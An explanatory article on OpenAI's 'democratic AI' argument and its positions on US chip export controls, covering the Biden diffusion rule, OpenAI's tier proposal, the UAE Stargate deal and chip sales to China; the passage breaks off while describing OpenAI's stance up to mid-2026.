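# OpenAI's "democratic AI" argument and its position on chip export controls

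## What OpenAI means by "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI"

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, uses "democratic AI" to mean AI that the United States and its allies build in keeping with principles it calls democratic. "Authoritarian AI" is its term for AI that undemocratic governments, above all China's, build or use to keep and extend their power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contrasted the two in an opinion article in The Washington Post in July 2024. The company has since used the contrast in proposals to the US government on chip exports, data centres, copyright and state law. Altman was still making the argument two years later, as Stan reported in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (2026).

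Besides Altman, OpenAI's main voice on policy is Chris Lehane, who signed its 2025 proposals as vice president of global affairs. He was chief global affairs officer by November 2026, when he published *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026), an essay on the next presidential election.

### Chips, weights and export controls

Advanced AI chips are the processors, mostly from the American company Nvidia, that train and run the largest AI models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, only a few factories in the world can make them, and governments can stop shipments at the border, so a country can limit a rival's supply fairly directly. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it. Keeping weights from a rival is therefore mostly a matter of computer security.

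Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to sell them. The United States announced its broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered high-performance chips, computers that contain them, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and machines for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese chip factories.

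The controls also apply outside the United States through the foreign direct product rule, which The Wire China described in a history of the policy. Under this rule, the US government claims authority over goods from any country if American inputs or know-how went into them, including chips from Taiwan. The controls stopped Nvidia from selling its two flagship chips, the A100 and the H100, in China. Nvidia designed modified versions for the Chinese market, and the Commerce Department banned those a year later.

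Officials gave military reasons first, saying that China used such chips for weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and for military planning. They also cited human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, said that China was using its computing power to track its own citizens, and that the controls showed American leadership in technology to be "about values as well as innovation". The government had therefore linked chips to values 21 months before OpenAI did so in Altman's article.

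### The op-ed of July 2024

Altman opened by asking who will control the future of AI. He described two possible futures and wrote that there is "no third option." In the first, the United States and its allies advance a global AI that spreads benefits and opens access. In the second, states and movements that "don't share our values" use AI to keep and expand their power.

Altman argued that the United States leads in AI but that authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world, and China's aim of leading in AI by 2030. He predicted that such governments will keep control of AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits. He also predicted that if they take the lead, they will find new ways to spy on their citizens, build cyberweapons, and force American and other companies to share user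 data. To counter them, he proposed a US-led coalition with its own strategy.

Putin's remark and the 2030 target are evidence of ambition, but Altman offered no evidence that authoritarian states would act as he predicted. His prediction about surveillance is the safest, since US officials had already described it as current Chinese practice. His prediction that authoritarian states would hoard the benefits looks much weaker. Less than eight months later, in OpenAI's submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) described the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "freely available" and treated that as part of the danger.

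Altman's strategy had four tasks:

- American companies should strengthen cyberdefence and data-centre security, so that hackers cannot steal model weights or training data.
- Government and industry should build far more data centres and power plants, and train more engineers and researchers.
- Washington should adopt a "commercial diplomacy policy" that makes clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code may sit in data centres abroad. Developers in partner countries should have ready access to open-source models.
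- The world needs new bodies to set norms for AI, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries.

Altman asked for clarity on export controls but did not say whether the rules should be tighter or looser. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, however, described him as urging additional controls. The same article quoted Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion" to make a case for subsidy. The infrastructure task fits Bade's reading well.

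The task on norms is in tension with the article's opening, because Altman wrote that it will require the United States to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He offered three possible models. One was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Another was a network of the AI safety institutes that Japan, Britain and other countries were setting up, with an investment fund to help countries add computing capacity. The last was ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, which the US government set up in 1998 and which is now an independent nonprofit with representatives from around the world. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, reported all four steps for Fortune and mentioned ICANN, but left out the dialogue with China.

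Altman's claim that there is "no third option" is compatible with dialogue if the two options are about who leads, because a leader can negotiate with the runner-up. ICANN would be the model, with an American foundation that others later join. But if the options are about what sort of world results, the claim conflicts with dialogue. An IAEA for AI would need China and Russia as members, as the real agency has, and a world where rivals accept common inspection is neither of the two that Altman described.

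The leadership reading fits the article better, because the investment fund would be open to countries that commit to "democratic AI protocols", which makes it a reward for joining a coalition. But on that reading the slogan means less than it seems to, only that someone will lead and that it had better be the United States. The article doesn't show that a narrow lead, a shared lead or a negotiated limit is impossible.

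A year earlier, Altman had emphasized cooperation with Chinese researchers. In June 2023 he spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that China's science ministry supports. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), he said that the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher" and that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, needed the best minds in the world, many of them Chinese. The two positions are compatible in principle, and Altman had more reason to be tactful with a Beijing audience than when writing in Washington. Still, his emphasis had changed considerably by 2024, when he presented China mainly as a rival and mentioned it as a partner in talks only under the last of his four headings.

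### The three principles

The op-ed left "democratic AI" without a definition. OpenAI (2025) supplied one on 13 January 2025, when it announced its Economic Blueprint, a set of proposals for the incoming Trump administration and the states. Democratic AI, on this account, reflects values the United States "has always stood for", and OpenAI named three:

- a free market with fair competition that drives innovation;
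- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following common-sense safety standards and answering for it when they don't;
- preventing governments from using AI to "amass power and control their citizens", or to menace other countries.

The full text of OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) first uses "democratic AI" to describe regulation. It says that rules for AI should rest on democratic values, and that this is "what we think of as 'democratic AI'". On the next page, it uses the term to describe the technology. Lehane repeated the list almost word for word in March 2025, but changed "values" to "principles" and called the standards "technical standards".

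OpenAI's list does not mention elections, courts, legislatures or any public say over what AI companies do. Free competition and freedom for developers are features of a liberal economy, and a country could have both without free elections. Only the limit on governments bears on the difference between democracy and dictatorship, and it applies to the US government as much as to China's. OpenAI introduced the list with "including", so it may not have meant the list to be complete.

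OpenAI never gave a separate list for "authoritarian AI". In the op-ed, the word "authoritarian" referred to how governments would use AI. In the March 2025 submission, it also referred to who built the AI, and Lehane contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). His example was DeepSeek, which he called state-subsidised and state-controlled. He argued that Chinese law obliges the company to hand over user data, and warned that the party could compel it to manipulate its models. He also claimed that its models are more likely to give instructions for crimes such as identity fraud. The only outside source he linked in that passage is a Cisco blog post on security risk in reasoning models. He cited nothing for the claim of state control, on which most of his argument depends.

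OpenAI also applied the term to domestic disputes. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers can train on copyrighted works and American ones cannot, America loses the race, "as does the success of democratic AI". Under a proposal on chip exports, countries could earn the best access to American technology by committing to "democratic AI principles".

By June 2026 the wording was looser. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* defined democratic AI as AI that follows democratic principles and "common-sense rules", helps people with hard problems and keeps them from harm. The definition no longer included the limit on governments, though the next sentence committed OpenAI to disrupting authoritarian regimes' use of AI against critics and communities. A week earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a general policy agenda that names neither China nor export controls.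 How much OpenAI relies on the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI seems to depend on the subject and the audience.

### Four meanings, and two hard cases

OpenAI's documents use "democratic AI" to refer to at least four things. The first is where a model is made, as in the contrasting label "CCP-built". The second is the values its outputs show, as when Altman wrote in the op-ed of "exporting the values that the technology upholds". The third is who controls development. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman promised to work for a world in which key decisions about AI are made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". The fourth is who can use the technology, and the same text commits OpenAI to putting general AI in as many hands as possible. A particular system can be democratic in some of these senses and not in others.

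| | Chinese open-weight model on American servers | American model in domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it made? | China | United States |
| What values do its outputs show? | The developer's, unless the operator retrains it | The developer's, within the task the agency sets |
| Who controls development? | A company under Chinese law | A company under American law |
| Who can use it? | Anyone with the chips to run it | The agency; the public may use similar models |

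Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. When an American firm runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, user data does not have to reach the developer, so Lehane's point about Chinese data law does not apply. His point about manipulation still applies, because a developer could train hidden faults into a model before releasing it.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told businesses in October 2026 to weigh "safety and security elements" before adopting Chinese models. In Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), an unnamed Chinese expert answered that deployment, data isolation and access permissions matter more than a developer's home country. The newspaper is state-run and has its own interest here, but the expert's argument can be judged separately from its source. The argument is right about data but doesn't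 address faults deliberately planted in a model.

The Chinese model may even provide better access than a closed American one. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that open weights allow activists to fight authoritarianism. By that argument, a model that OpenAI would class as authoritarian because of its origin serves a democratic purpose.

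Surveillance is the harder case for OpenAI, because an American model that a government uses to control its citizens fails OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI. Lehane wrote in 2025 that the US government should set an example "of governments using AI to keep their people safe, prosperous, and free". The issue became practical in early 2026, when Anthropic, a rival developer, said that its talks with the Pentagon had collapsed because it could not get bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons into the contract. President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools, and OpenAI then signed a contract with the Pentagon. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take the contract without running into the same problem.

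OpenAI replied that it had three red lines, one of them against mass domestic surveillance. But the contract language it published also allowed "all lawful purposes", as Notebookcheck reported. After a backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March and said that defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 8 July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In the accompanying principles, it refused to support mass domestic surveillance, which it defined as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, inferring people's sensitive traits in order to disadvantage them, retaliating against the lawful exercise of rights, and fabricating evidence. The bans on retaliation and fabrication are firm, but the ban on monitoring does not cover a programme that a legislature has authorised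 with some constraints. OpenAI accepts this openly, writing that hard choices about privacy and force "belong to" governments that answer to their publics and act within the rule of law.

That position is defensible, but it differs from the one of January 2025. The earlier principle condemned a use of AI, whereas under the later one, whether a use is acceptable depends mostly on whether the right institutions approved it. The same document also concedes that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and that strategic alignment may count when deciding whether to work with them. "The United States and allied nations" and "democracies" are overlapping groups, but the op-ed had treated them as one.

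### Deliberation, consent and the nobody-voted objection

OpenAI once used "democratic" differently, to describe a decision-making procedure that was not tied to any nation. In May 2023 its nonprofit arm announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides transparently. OpenAI wrote that "no single individual, company, or even country" should dictate those decisions.

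Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied to OpenAI's grant programme for public input on AI behaviour. Each winner had to involve at least 500 participants, on questions such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or how it should discuss public figures. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that opinions often shifted, sometimes from one day to the next, and that people recruited online leaned optimistic about AI. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines, including on vaccine information, that each won over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The programme was a serious attempt at public control, but only over model behaviour. Its results did not bind the company, and it did not cover whether to build more powerful systems or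 how fast.

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, September 2026), Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of the AI companies, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic talk about democracy but never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, but no such board exists. Torres calls the promise a lie, though the facts are equally consistent with OpenAI having planned the board and later dropped the idea.

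Torres goes further and claims that the public would vote to end AI development altogether, which the evidence doesn't establish. A 2026 Pew survey that Torres cites found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned, but people can be concerned about AI without wanting to stop it. Lehane cites polling in which 66% supported continued development, most of them with stronger safeguards, and 24% wanted a pause, though he is an interested party and doesn't give the question wording. Whatever the public would choose, the complaint about consent still applies because nobody has held a vote.

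The best reply is that democracies rarely put a technology to a vote. People elect legislators, legislators pass laws, and courts enforce them against companies. Nobody voted on the car, but elected governments still imposed speed limits and driving licences. A Chinese citizen has no comparable power over DeepSeek, so the two systems differ even if OpenAI's own governance is no more democratic than any other firm's. OpenAI now makes this argument itself. In its July 2026 principles it admits that it "is not elected", and in a June statement that MLex (2026) summarised, it wrote that democratic governments must "ultimately determine the rules".

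The strength of the reply depends on whether companies accept constraints, and OpenAI's record on this has changed. The Economic Blueprint also compares AI to the car, but it uses Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 as a warning. The act made a person walk ahead of each vehicle and, according to OpenAI, stunted the industry. In March 2025 Lehane listed American state AI laws among China's advantages, and asked for relief from 781 state bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By June 2026 OpenAI had moved towards accepting outside control. It supported frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and wanted Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models, though it still wanted a federal framework to override state rules on the same risks. It is still unclear, as The Decoder pointed out when Altman published his principles in April,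 how democratic processes are supposed to decide while AI labs put millions into lobbying through super PACs, the American political committees that can spend without limit on elections.

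## Selling AI to the rest of the world: the diffusion rule and OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's most detailed attempt to turn "democratic AI" into policy was its advice on selling chips to countries that are neither close American allies nor China. It gave that advice in March 2025 in response to the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued two months earlier, in its last days in office.

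Earlier chip controls mainly targeted China and a few other countries. The new rule covered the whole world, because chips were increasingly reaching China through third countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that cloud companies want to build wherever power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that every new site abroad is another place chips can be smuggled from. US officials couldn't watch every site, so they limited how many chips most countries could hold, which would leave fewer to smuggle.

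### How the diffusion rule worked

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 countries in Tier I, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy as many advanced chips as they liked. Tier III was for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and the US government would refuse licences for them by default. All other countries were in Tier II.

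Tier II grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen. It also included Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members. CSIS infers that Washington wanted partners whose enforcement of export rules matched its own, and that being an ally was not enough. Being a democracy was not enough either, which matters for OpenAI's later proposal.

Each Tier II country could import the equivalent of 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips in total through 2027, which would cost about $1.25 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 chips of an older and slower type, so the cap was enough for a serious national project by that year's standards, though much less impressive by those of 2025. The government measured the cap in processing power, so a country that bought newer chips could import fewer of them, about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s.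 The cap stayed the same while the leading American companies' computing power kept growing.

There were three ways around the cap:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's total.
- **Universal status.** A vetted company from the United States or another Tier I country could build in Tier II countries without a licence for each shipment. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and 75% in Tier I countries overall, with no more than 7% in any single Tier II country.
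- **National status.** A vetted company from a Tier II country could build up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. It had to meet strict security requirements and show that it was cutting its supply-chain ties with China.

Chips that went to companies with either status did not count against the host country's cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The cap of 49,901 therefore applied only to unvetted buyers, and a country could host far more chips if companies that Washington trusted owned them.

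The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, including models that foreign companies had trained on US-controlled chips. Open-weight models were exempt. CSIS thought this might backfire by pushing Tier II countries towards open models, where Chinese developers were strong. It also expected some of these countries to resent the caps and build their own modest AI industries, independent of both Washington and Beijing.

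### OpenAI's proposal of March 2025

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but change which countries belonged in each. In its 13 March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane proposed replacing the fixed list of allies with tests based on a country's conduct.

| | Biden administration's rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tier I | 18 listed countries, with no limit on chips | Allies, plus countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a low risk of diverting chips |
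| Tier II | Most of the world, with a cap for each country | Only countries with a history of letting chips or other US technology reach Tier III |
| Tier III | Countries under a US arms embargo | China, countries aligned with it, and others under a US arms embargo |

Lehane asked the government to remove the country caps. Tier II countries would face tighter security requirements, but they could move into Tier I through a "transparent process". Before then, a buyer in a Tier II country could still import advanced chips if it met Tier I security standards and added further safeguards, such as hardware mechanisms to prevent diversion.

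Tier III would have no access to "democratic AI systems". Lehane suggested that controls on these countries might expand to chips for large-scale inference (running finished models for users) and for reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards. The controls might also cover components for making chips and data centres. OpenAI was therefore asking for looser rules for most of the world and possibly tighter ones for China.

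Lehane's reasoning came from marketing, where companies often distinguish their total addressable market, everyone who might conceivably buy, from their serviceable addressable market, the part they can realistically reach. He defined the total market as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the serviceable market as the countries that "prefer to build AI on democratic rails". He thought the government should help as many of those countries as possible to commit. His goal, which he called "winning diffusion", was to get as much of the world as possible to align with democratic values and build on democratic infrastructure.

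A country can meet one of those goals without the other. Its government can buy American chips and ChatGPT subscriptions without giving its citizens any more freedom. Lehane addressed this by saying that Tier I countries should deploy AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". But he didn't say how to measure that, and he left the US government to set out the principles. A country might qualify with a pledge, or it might need free courts and a free press.

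The tiers also left out any country that is not an American ally, makes no democratic commitment, has a clean record on smuggling and is not aligned with China. Such a country doesn't qualify for Tier I, but Tier II is "limited to only" countries with a record of leaks, and Tier III is for China's partners and embargoed states. Several rich non-democracies that want data centres could plausibly fit this description.

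Under Lehane's other conditions, data centres in Tier I countries would have to stay under the control of companies from Tier I countries, and could not use Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's chips, or do military or intelligence work for Tier III countries or "human rights violators". He was less keen on requiring licences for model weights, and argued that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against getting other countries to use American models.

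### What other companies wanted

Anthropic supported the diffusion rule and wanted parts of it tightened. In its own submission that month, it proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips. It also suggested lowering the limit on small orders that don't need a licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones. Google opposed the rule, arguing that it put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies.

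Microsoft's position was close to OpenAI's but did not depend on democratic principles. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, its president, Brad Smith, said that the caps had sent 120 countries the message that they couldn't count on the United States for AI. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press (Lima-Strong, 2025), he proposed dropping the caps and keeping the security requirements. Trusted operators could then run even the most advanced chips abroad, provided they prevented diversion, kept out the Chinese military and blocked uses such as designing biological weapons. An inspector can check most of those conditions much more easily than whether a country is using AI to promote freedom, so Microsoft's version would have been easier to enforce.

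All three companies had commercial reasons for wanting more data centres abroad. Altman acknowledged his own at the same hearing, saying he was "talking my book a little bit" as he argued that the United States had to win with products as well as chips and models.

### Altman at the Senate, and the repeal

By the time Altman testified, President Trump had already confirmed that he would repeal the rule. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked what should replace it. He said that Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, "even in China", and that others wanted to restrict at least the most advanced ones.

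Altman said he was glad to see the rule go but that some constraints would still be necessary. He thought "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" was roughly the right approach. OpenAI planned to build its largest data centres, train its models and do its core research in the United States, and to build inference centres with partners abroad. He did not say whether Nvidia should be able to sell to China.

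Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked the government to keep the three-tier framework. Altman changed position when he welcomed the repeal, though perhaps not by much, since OpenAI had also wanted to remove the caps that made Tier II restrictive. His plan to train models in the US and run them abroad would also have fit within the Biden rule, which reserved the training of frontier models for Tier I countries.

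At the hearing, he argued for exports as a source of American influence. "We want the whole world on the US stack," he told Senator Andy Kim, meaning everything from chips to applications, and he compared the benefit to the leverage the United States gets from the iPhone and Google. He did not mention the democratic commitments that Lehane had proposed for Tier I.

Senator Maria Cantwell proposed something closer to a literal version of democratic AI: a "tech NATO" in which five technologically advanced democracies would set the rules and warn other countries against using suppliers with government back doors. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, agreed with the objective but predicted that countries outside the group would take whatever AI they could get.

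On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced the repeal and told its staff not to enforce the rule. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it.

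The department sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The earlier rule was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026.

### What replaced it

The Trump administration now promotes AI exports through one programme and restricts them through separate rules. The promotion began in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Its stated aims are worldwide adoption of American AI, stronger relationships with allies and continued technological dominance. These are very close to "winning diffusion", but they do not include OpenAI's condition about citizens' freedoms.

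Under the order, the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025. The program selects "full-stack" packages of American technology to promote abroad, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies could submit proposals between April and June 2026. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), they would receive a decision within 60 days of submitting a complete application.

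The restrictions are in the November 2026 rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the main changes. The rule removed most of the Biden framework, including the control on model weights, and restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. It also added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. These added requirements resemble OpenAI's version of Tier II, in which a country faces stricter treatment because chips sent there might be diverted.

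The biggest addition concerns remote access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could legally ship to them. CSIS had expected ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

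Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than half of what a Tier II buyer could have ordered without a licence under the Biden rule. On this point, the Trump administration has gone further than the Biden administration. BIS (2026) said the requirement is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

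### The United Arab Emirates

OpenAI launched "OpenAI for Countries" on 7 May 2025, the day before Altman testified. It offered to help governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT for their citizens. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread democratic AI.

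Two weeks later, OpenAI announced the first partnership, with the United Arab Emirates. Stargate UAE was to be a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies and does not allow political parties. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave it 18 points out of 100 in its 2025 report and classed it as "Not Free". G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

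The Biden rule put the UAE in Tier II. A gigawatt can power roughly 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's 2025 chips, so the country cap of about 13,200 GB300s would have covered around 3% of the project. G42 could have applied for national status, and CSIS thought Emirati companies were well placed to get it. That status would have allowed about 84,000 GB300s by the end of 2027, roughly enough for the first 200 megawatts.

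An American company could have owned the chips instead. But the 7% limit meant it would have needed more than 14 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide to put one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which is probably more than any company had in 2025. OpenAI might also have needed a licence to send its most advanced weights there. The first phase looks possible under the Biden rule, but completing the full project by 2027 does not.

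**Under OpenAI's proposal,** the UAE's tier would depend on how strictly US officials interpret the democratic commitment. The UAE could easily sign a statement of principles, but it would struggle to show that it uses AI to promote its citizens' freedoms. If it failed that test, it would belong in Tier II if officials found a history of leaks, and otherwise it would fit neither Tier I nor Tier II. The data centre could probably go ahead even if the UAE were in Tier II, because there would be no cap and a sufficiently secure buyer could still import the chips. The democratic test would therefore do little to stop a project like this one, even though it was what made OpenAI's proposal democratic.

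Since the repeal, the UAE's access to chips has depended on negotiation. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, more than two and a half times the old country cap. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that by August 2026 the administration had "significantly relaxed" its AI export controls on the country, and that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. The new rule on remote access covers chips in Abu Dhabi, but it restricts Chinese companies' access to them and does not address how the Emirati government treats its own people.

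The objection to calling this democratic AI is that OpenAI's principles oppose governments using AI to control their citizens, and the UAE's citizens cannot vote out rulers who do this. Smith praised Abu Dhabi at the Senate hearing because people there can already use a single AI system for many dealings with the government. Such a system may well be convenient, but it could also give an unelected government a detailed record of its citizens' lives.

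OpenAI answers that these countries will build AI anyway and would otherwise use Chinese technology. Lehane had warned in March that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI projects and would go to ones "backed and shaped by the CCP" if the United States didn't move fast. At the hearing, Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, made a similar prediction about countries that found American chips hard to obtain.

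The evidence for this was fairly weak in early 2025. CSIS judged that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not fill the gap in the short term. The UAE wanted the best chips, and only American companies could supply them in quantity, so Washington and OpenAI had considerable bargaining power. The argument gets stronger as Chinese chips improve, and a country that has built its systems around one supplier may not switch later.

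But even if the prediction is right, it is an argument for American influence, and it would justify selling to almost any government that might otherwise buy from China. OpenAI conceded part of this in its July 2026 principles, which allowed for allies that are not clearly democratic. Its claim to be spreading democratic AI in Abu Dhabi would be stronger if OpenAI could point to limits the Emirati government had accepted on its own use of the technology, such as a ban on using it to monitor dissidents.

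## Keeping chips and models from China: what OpenAI has asked for since 2025

OpenAI justified selling AI to countries like the UAE by arguing that they would otherwise buy it from China. The same reasoning can support selling chips to China, because a Chinese lab that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. But OpenAI did not extend this argument to China, and in March 2025 it wanted China to have no American AI while most of the world got more of it.

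A policy of denial withholds technology to slow a rival. It succeeds if Chinese labs build weaker systems or take longer to build them, while the aim of promotion abroad is for more countries to use American technology. A government can pursue both, but they conflict over any country from which chips might reach China, and over China itself, because refusing a licence also means losing a sale.

### The case for and against denial

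A lab with fewer chips has to train smaller models, spend longer on each one or run fewer experiments, and it can serve fewer users. In FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), 22 people, mostly from think tanks and advocacy groups, made this case to the leaders of Congress. They wrote that without the most advanced chips, "no one can build or deploy frontier AI systems", and that American controls had made Chinese labs less competitive. They also wrote that the United States and its allies should shape the future of AI, much as Altman had two years earlier.

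"No one" is too strong, since DeepSeek and others have built capable models under the controls. But Chinese labs do seem to want the chips badly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in January 2025 that ending the controls would be a "huge victory" for China and DeepSeek (Goldman, 2025, in Fortune). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The forecast comes from people with a stake in the rules, but it suggests that access to chips is a real constraint.

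Opponents reply that denying China chips speeds the growth of its own chip industry and costs American companies sales that would have paid for research. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* makes the commercial argument against one bill to restrict chip sales. An essay from Brookings, another Washington think tank, cites work by James Lewis of CSIS showing that badly designed controls have often backfired.

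China's chipmakers have not yet caught up. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said Nvidia's H200, the best chip of its previous generation, was six times better than anything available to China. The speaker added that China did not plan to match it for two years. An analyst quoted by Semafor called Huawei's chips "lousy" and said export controls were the reason.

This evidence supports some controls more than others, though. Huawei's chips are weak largely because the United States cut the company off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and kept the best chipmaking machines out of China. A ban on selling finished Nvidia chips to China, by contrast, removes Huawei's strongest competitor at home. It's therefore consistent to favour strict controls on machines and looser ones on chips.

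The Brookings essay argues that loosening export controls may be right if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is not imminent, because lost markets would then matter more than a few years' delay. If superintelligence is close, that delay could matter enormously.

### What Washington has allowed

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the Biden administration's limits on sales to China. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 but changed course in July. After Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump that month, the company said it could get licences to export certain chips to China, according to Axios (2025).

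In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their China sales in exchange for licences. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the deal showed "political whim" rather than careful thought about Chinese military power. The logic of her criticism, at least, seems right. A fee does not make a chip less useful to an army, so if the H20 was dangerous, the payment did not reduce the danger, and if it was harmless, there had been no reason to block it.

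In December 2025 Trump went much further and announced licences for the H200. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". The administration set up the licensing in January 2026, a step that the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls an inflection point for the controls.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May Nvidia had not sold them any because Beijing objected, according to a second Brookings essay. Beijing may have softened its position since then. Domino Theory cites a report in The Information that Beijing would let some of China's biggest AI companies buy a limited number.

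Beijing's objections are a problem for both sides of the argument. If China turns down better chips to protect its own industry, selling them can't do much to stop that industry from growing. But as long as Beijing refuses the H200, American restrictions aren't what keeps the chip out of Chinese labs.

The administration tightened the rules in one area, remote access, with its November 2026 rule. By then it was willing to sell China the H200 directly while restricting the rental of chips in Malaysia, which is hard to explain as a single strategy of denying China chips.

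### OpenAI's position up to the summer of 2026

OpenAI initially supported keeping China under "strict export controls", as it told the administration in March 2025 (quoted in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*).

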